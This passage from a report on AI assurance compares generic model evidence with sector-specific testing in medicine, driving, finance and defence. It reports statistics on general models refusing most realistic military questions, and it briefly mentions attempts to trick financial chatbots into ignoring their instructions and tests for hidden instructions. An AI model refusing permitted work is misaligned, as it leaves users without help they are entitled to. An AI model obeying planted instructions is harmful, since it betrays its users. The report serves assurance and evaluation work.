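| Evidence | Clinical notes | In-car assistant | Credit file review | Intelligence summaries |
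|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training summary and known weaknesses | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
| Security of the weights | Carries over | New if the model runs in the car | Carries over | New, for the ministry's network |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over | New if the ministry retrains the model |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Partly; add tests with referral letters | Partly; add tests with web pages | Partly; add tests with applicants' documents | Partly; add tests with planted reports |
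| Accuracy | New, on consultations | New, on speech in a noisy car | New, on credit files and by group | New, on classified reports |
| Effect on the people who use it | New, with doctors | New, with drivers | New, with loan officers | New, with analysts |
| Acceptance criterion | New | New | New | New |

Even the security of the weights can depend on how the model is deployed. If a car maker installs the model in a million cars, thieves have a million copies to attack, however well the developer guards its own servers. The clinical supplier and an American bank also have less sector guidance to work from, because the main documents on machine learning in medical devices and on bank models exclude generative AI.

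### Connecting the two kinds of evidence

Researchers at the University of York have approached this problem by starting from the finished product. Their 2021 method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. The method is designed for models with a specific purpose, such as recognising pedestrians.

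The supplier of the note-taking tool could follow only some of these stages. It could identify a hazard, such as a doctor prescribing penicillin to an allergic patient because the note omitted the allergy. It could then set a limit of one omission per 1,000 consultations in which an allergy comes up, test the tool against that limit and monitor it in the clinic. But the model's developer chose the training data and trained the model without this purpose in mind, so the supplier can't show that the training covered enough conversations about allergies.

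An outside check can make up for some of the missing evidence. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that engineers should check a model's output externally instead of trying to make the model trustworthy. Suppose the model omits one allergy in 200, and an ordinary program compares each note with the allergies already in the patient's record. If one in ten of the omitted allergies is not yet in the record, the program catches the other nine, and the omission rate falls to one in 2,000, which is within the limit. If an update made the model twice as likely to omit allergies, the rate would rise to one in 1,000, which would still be acceptable as long as the share of omitted allergies not yet in the record stayed the same. The check therefore makes the supplier less dependent on the developer's update schedule.

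This works because a program can easily compare two lists of allergies. No simple program can check whether a note fairly describes what worried the patient. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking complex output will often require more AI. They want the checking AI to differ from the model it monitors and to be demonstrably more reliable, which may be hard if the best available model is already doing the main job.

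York's later work also covers general-purpose models. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case with four connected parts. One covers ethics, including how to balance safety against privacy or fairness, and another covers the safety of the whole system. The other two cover purpose-specific models, using AMLAS, and general-purpose models. The part on general-purpose models relies on evidence such as capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

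This is a sensible place for evidence about a model, because the evidence then supports a claim about a system instead of replacing it. But the templates for the general-purpose part are still preliminary, and the hardest work is connecting that part to the system, which requires the integrator to show that the developer's assumptions hold. In the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, Habli more modestly called the proposal a first step. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, build on it for companies that integrate closed-source models, and warn that the complexity of developing such models can exceed what established assurance methods were designed for.

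Developers could make that connection easier by giving customers a package of evidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular assurance cases, in which a manufacturer builds its case on its suppliers' cases. A component's digital file would link its safety argument to the hazard analysis, the design and models of how errors spread. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to provide software interfaces that let customers obtain assurance evidence and add their own checks. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers supply a test environment that outsiders can rerun, along with a list of tested and untested functions.

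For a language model, the package should also identify the version, commit the developer to giving notice of changes, and break down the results by type of document. With separate figures for typed and handwritten letters, the customer with equal numbers of both could have worked out the 1.6% error rate before buying. Providing them would take the developer almost no extra work, because it needed both figures to calculate the average.

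Developers still have reasons to withhold evidence. A list of weaknesses is useful to competitors and attackers, and a written guarantee could make the developer liable when a product fails. A defence ministry can refuse to buy without the evidence, but a small clinical supplier probably can't. The written agreements that the AI Act requires for components of high-risk systems should help the supplier, and the voluntary model file that the FDA has proposed could too. But both leave developers a lot of discretion over what to include. Even with complete evidence, the supplier would have to find out how well the developer's results predict the model's performance on real consultations.

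## Whether generic test results hold up in specific sectors

Whether a model that does well in general tests will also do well in a clinic's note-taking tool depends on what the tests measured. Capability, meaning how well a model can do a task, seems to carry over between sectors better than safety behaviour, meaning which requests a model refuses and which content it flags. Results with real users are harder to predict than either.

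Most of the published studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, which are well behind the best ones on sale in December 2026. The absolute scores in these studies are therefore out of date, but the differences between types of test may remain valid for longer.

### Capability

Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and two colleagues compared about 100 public language models and found that a few shared factors accounted for nearly all the variation in their scores on standard benchmarks, from school science to programming. Specialised training isn't always an advantage. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, a general model, beat Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 on medical exam questions after they improved their prompts for GPT-4.

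General models also know a lot of military law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, while guessing among the three options would get about 33%. Newer and larger models were not always better. Qwen 3 Next 80B scored 82.4%, while the older and much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 90.9%.

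These scores probably overstate how well the models would advise a commander. One question concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. One wrong answer forbids any attack that harms civilians and the other allows all such attacks, so someone who had never read the law of war could find the correct answer by picking the moderate option. The question also states that the military advantage is significant, which a real commander would have to judge. With 519 questions, chance can move a score near 95% by about two points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the best models.

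In driving, a model can score well on a test without using the images it is supposed to rely on. DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested 12 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on questions about road scenes with clear images, degraded images or no image. The models often gave plausible answers even without an image. A model that always recommends slowing down at junctions would be right much of the time. Repeating a test without the images is an easy way to find out how much of a score depends on seeing the road, and a generic standard could require it.

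The company with the driverless shuttle would still need its own tests, because a question about a road scene doesn't measure whether a detector recognises a pedestrian within 1.4 seconds.

### Safety filters in finance

Many companies use a safety filter, a separate model that checks users' queries to a language model and the replies it gives. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether general filters work in finance. It uses data from four exercises at Bloomberg in which people tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. Annotators judged 5,898 of the 10,400 queries and 772 of the 7,340 replies to be risky. Experts also wrote 649 normal business queries that no filter should block.

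The researchers ran four filters with their default instructions, then again with instructions that described the financial risks:

| Filter | Risky queries caught, default | Risky queries caught, financial instructions | Normal queries blocked, default | Normal queries blocked, financial instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
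| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0% | 32.8% |

With default instructions, the filters caught only 1% to 12% of the risky replies. The financial instructions helped ShieldGemma more than the other filters, but with them it also blocked almost a third of normal business. If one query in 1,000 were risky, it would raise more than 900 false alarms for each risky query it caught.

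Part of the problem is that risk means something different in finance. "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks the US stock market) is a harmless question for most chatbots, so a general filter shouldn't flag it, but a financial firm has to follow rules on investment advice. Also, more than a quarter of the risky queries were attempts to trick the system into ignoring its instructions, and Llama Guard's makers offer a separate tool for those.

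However, the filters also did badly on subjects they were trained to cover. Llama Guard 3's makers report an F1 score of 0.94 on their own test, but Gehrmann and colleagues measured 0.34 on content about violence, weapons, drugs and similar subjects in the Bloomberg data. F1 combines the share of risky items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Different definitions explain some of the drop, but the researchers think they don't explain most of it.

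Those filters date from 2023 and 2024. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, tested newer models on 1,020 exchanges that financial experts had labelled under Chinese financial rules. The team, mostly from Alibaba, also trained its own small filter, FinGuard, on those rules. The table gives F1 scores out of 100:

| Model | Queries | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard (small, trained on financial rules) | 90.2 | 85.4 |
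| Qwen3.5-397B (large, general) | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 (large, general) | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| PolyGuard (general safety filter) | 52.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting (general safety filter) | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| A program that flags everything | 84.4 | 47.2 |

The last row follows from the share of risky items in the benchmark. Because 73% of the queries are risky, a program that flagged every query would score higher than GPT-5.1, but it would be useless to a bank because it would block every legitimate customer. The scores for replies are more informative, since only 31% of the replies are risky.

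Large general models beat all the general safety filters on queries, but the strict version of Qwen3Guard beat the large general models on replies. A specialised safety tool is therefore not always the better choice.

A buyer who relied on generic results to choose between Qwen3Guard's strict and loose settings could also pick the wrong one for finance. On general safety benchmarks for replies, the loose setting averages slightly higher, at 86.8 against 85.9 for the strict setting. On financial replies, the loose setting scored 19.4 and the strict one 73.5.

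FinGuard had an advantage on the benchmark because its training data came from the same process. Dou and colleagues therefore also tested it on 100 risky queries based on policy documents from sources it had not seen. It caught 52 of them (a score of 68.4), and 88 after further training based on those documents (a score of 93.6). The test included no acceptable queries, so it can't show how many of those FinGuard would have blocked. The first result suggests that a filter made for one set of financial rules can miss many risky queries under another.

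### Refusals in defence

A model can also be too cautious for its users. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, gave 31 general models and three military ones 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The veterans chose realistic, common questions that a model might consider unsafe. The results varied enormously:

| Model | Answered | Refused |
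|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, modified to refuse less (military) | 69.5% | 29.0% |

In the remaining cases, the model avoided the question, returned nothing or lacked the information.

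EdgeRunner 20B is a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b adapted for military work. The original model also answered 3.0% of the questions, so the military training made almost no difference to refusals. A ministry that tested the adapted model only on military knowledge could miss this. A separate modification did reduce refusals, but the developer's evidence on resistance to misuse no longer applies after such a change.

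FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes the three military models, so they have an interest in showing that general models refuse too much. Their results don't entirely favour the company, since DeepSeek R1 answered more questions than two of EdgeRunner's models. Another language model classified the responses. Three models used for this task agreed with each other at least 98.6% of the time, but they could make the same mistakes, and the researchers left a direct check against human labels to future work.

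The veterans also picked questions that were likely to cause refusals, so the percentages don't show how often a soldier would get a refusal in ordinary use. Johns and colleagues, who had screened their questions to avoid violence, found refusal rates no higher than 1.7% in their test of military law.

GPT-5 Mini answered about 94% of the legal questions correctly, but it answered only 3.5% of the veterans' questions at all. DeepSeek R1 answered a larger share of the veterans' questions than any other general model, yet it refused legal questions in nine of the 12 categories. A refusal rate on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even within defence. A ministry would learn more from testing a model on a random sample of a few hundred questions that its staff really ask than from either benchmark.

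Some refusals may be right outside the army, because a public chatbot's developer usually can't tell who is asking how a roadside bomb works. A ministry that controls who can log in has better grounds for allowing an answer.

### Medical chatbots with real users

Users can do badly with a model even when it has the right knowledge and gives acceptable answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

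Each participant read one or two scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Performance fell at each step between the model and the user's final answer:

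| Who identified at least one relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| The participant, after the conversation | Less than 34.5% |

The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not clearly differ in choosing what to do, and participants made the right choice only 43% of the time overall. Even alone, the models were weaker at this task than at naming conditions, choosing correctly 56.3% of the time on average.

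Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

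Ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions had little connection with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones.

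The trial's participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe the symptoms better than someone reading about them, or might panic and describe them worse. The ten scenarios cover a tiny part of medicine. The three chatbots used models from 2024, and current models may be much better at asking for missing information. Repeating the trial with current models could settle whether they are, which a higher exam score can't do.

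Newer medical benchmarks are more realistic than exams. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests a model on 5,000 health conversations and grades its replies against criteria written by 262 doctors. A good score is evidence that the replies are sound, but HealthBench doesn't test whether patients understand them and correctly decide whether to call an ambulance. Many of the failures in the British trial occurred at that stage.

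The supplier should test the note-taking tool with doctors, who would be its users, even though they know which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI help did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than doctors using it. The supplier could find a gap as large as the one in the trial with fewer than the trial's 1,298 participants. If the model succeeded in 95% of cases by itself and doctors using it succeeded in only 15 of 30 realistic consultations, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

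### What people who do assurance report

People who assess AI systems also disagree about how much of their work can be generic. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outside assessors could use in any sector. The assessors interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects. They grade both the organisation's process and the results at each stage of the system's life, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and write a report with recommendations.

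The researchers tried the process on two systems, a tool that labels business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people who had worked on or used the systems, and found problems that a test of the model would have missed. The company had built the labelling tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI. One designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed the tool.

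Six experts then reviewed the process. Three had a background in financial services, two worked at a car company and one worked at a non-profit. Most thought the process was sound, but one considered it less suitable for general-purpose AI and another found it too high-level. Three suggested that a domain-specific version could make companies more willing to take part. This is a practical argument for overlays, whether or not they improve the evidence.

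Six interviews are better for finding objections than for estimating how common they are. If 40% of experts would raise an objection, there is a 95% chance that at least one of six randomly chosen experts will mention it. But when one expert in six objects, the true share could be from below 1% to about 64%. The researchers also found the experts partly through their own contacts, so even that range is too narrow.

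A more serious gap in the trial is that Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of results. They also carried out the assessments themselves, and nobody compared the process with an ordinary audit. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsors a centre that helped fund the work.

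The people whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed in March and April 2026 largely agreed on what makes a system trustworthy. It does what it should, does it consistently and does nothing else. They disagreed about how to establish that:

- A developer of airline crew-planning software measures the outcomes in use.
- A consultant on underwater vehicles relies on tests in stages, and described a $5 million vehicle that went off course after engineers gave it more autonomy without repeating them.
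- An architect of defence surveillance systems accepts some variation in a model's output if the facts are correct and the result is within an agreed margin.
- The head of a government digital platform assumes that the model can't be trusted and never lets it see personal data.

These people could therefore all accept the same generic definition of trustworthiness and still ask a supplier for different evidence. But the study had only one participant each from defence, automotive software and retail banking, and none from healthcare, so differences between them could come from their sectors, their employers or their own opinions. Fairness did not emerge as a main concern, probably because most participants were software architects and other technical staff rather than, for example, lawyers at lenders, who would likely have raised it.

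The trade association techUK looked at sectors more directly through a series of events in June 2025. Its paper *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025) covers justice and emergency services, finance, education, health and social care, and defence, but not cars. It found substantial expertise that applies in any sector, but also that each sector's risks, rules and resources affect how organisations put ethical principles into practice. The research is qualitative and techUK represents technology companies, so the paper can show which problems practitioners raise but not how common they are.

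techUK recommends building on existing assurance practices instead of inventing new ones, adapting them to each sector, and setting up formal ways for sectors to learn from each other. Education could benefit most from the last of these. Schools often can't check what suppliers tell them about their products, whereas banks have years of experience in validating models they did not build.
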